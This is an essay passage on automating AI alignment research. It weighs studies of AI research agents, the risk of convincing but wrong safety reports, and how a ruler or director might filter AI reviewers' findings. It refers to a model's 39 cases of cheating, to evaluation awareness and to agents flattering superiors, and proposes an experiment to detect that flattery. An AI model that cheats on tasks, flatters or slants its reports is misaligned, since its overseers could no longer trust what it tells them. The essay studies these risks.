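In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research safely is possible, though there are many ways to fail. He calls it basically the key question for solving alignment. His intermediate goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best humans. He expects experimental work to be easier to automate than conceptual work, because experiments give better feedback, and he wants to use progress there to help with conceptual problems. For instance, agents might first improve methods for finding faults planted in a model. People could then use those methods to check an AI before relying on its arguments about systems that nobody has built.

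The study by Chen and colleagues supports the first step. The study by Kirgis and colleagues complicates it, because their questions were also experimental, and the agents chose poor experiments even though they could run any they liked. But the graders had little trouble recognising the failure, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. This fits Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate experimental research, even though the agents could not yet do such research well.

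But those graders had spent months answering the same questions. On an unsolved alignment problem, nobody has an answer to compare with the agent's, so it would be harder to catch the convincing but wrong safety report that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Chen and colleagues cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for choosing failures that already had benchmarks, and say their own results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

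A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the broader objection that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter argues that progress in capability eventually shows up in things anyone can count, such as revenue or the production of chips and electricity, while judgements of alignment depend on fallible people. The commenter adds that failures in capability research are easier to recover from.

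If so, giving AI research agents to both alignment and capability scientists could widen the gap between the two fields. A ruler could respond by giving the agents only to his alignment scientists, which is easier for a single authority than for a group of competing companies. He would still have to stop them from doing capability work under the name of safety, which would be hard to notice when scores on safety benchmarks rise with capability.

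### Bad news without a penalty

None of these experiments took place under a regime that punishes bad news. The graders could give a paper 1 out of 6 without risking their jobs, and Anthropic could publish the 39 cases of cheating by its own model. The results therefore don't show how human scientists would use the same benchmarks and agents if a bad result could end their careers.

The people who run an AI researcher decide which of its reports to pass on, and unlike the AI, they can be sent to prison. Suppose an AI reviewer finds the fault in an unsafe system 80 per cent of the time. If a frightened director runs it ten times, and the runs are independent, he has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report to send to the ruler. To prevent this, the ruler would need to receive every report directly, including those from runs that the director calls mistakes.

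The agents might also flatter their superiors, for example by calling a doubtful result promising. UK AISI, where Bowkis and colleagues work, found no unprompted sabotage of research in the models it tested, though it warns about rising evaluation awareness. That finding doesn't rule out flattery, because an agent can flatter without sabotaging anything.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether AI agents adjust their reports to what a superior wants to hear. They could plant a fault in a model and ask agents to assess it, telling half of them that the director wants to hear about problems and the other half that he will close the project if there are any. A difference between the two sets of reports would show how far the agents adjust. The experiment would reveal much less about people, because researchers could not ethically threaten human scientists with prison to see what they would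 report.
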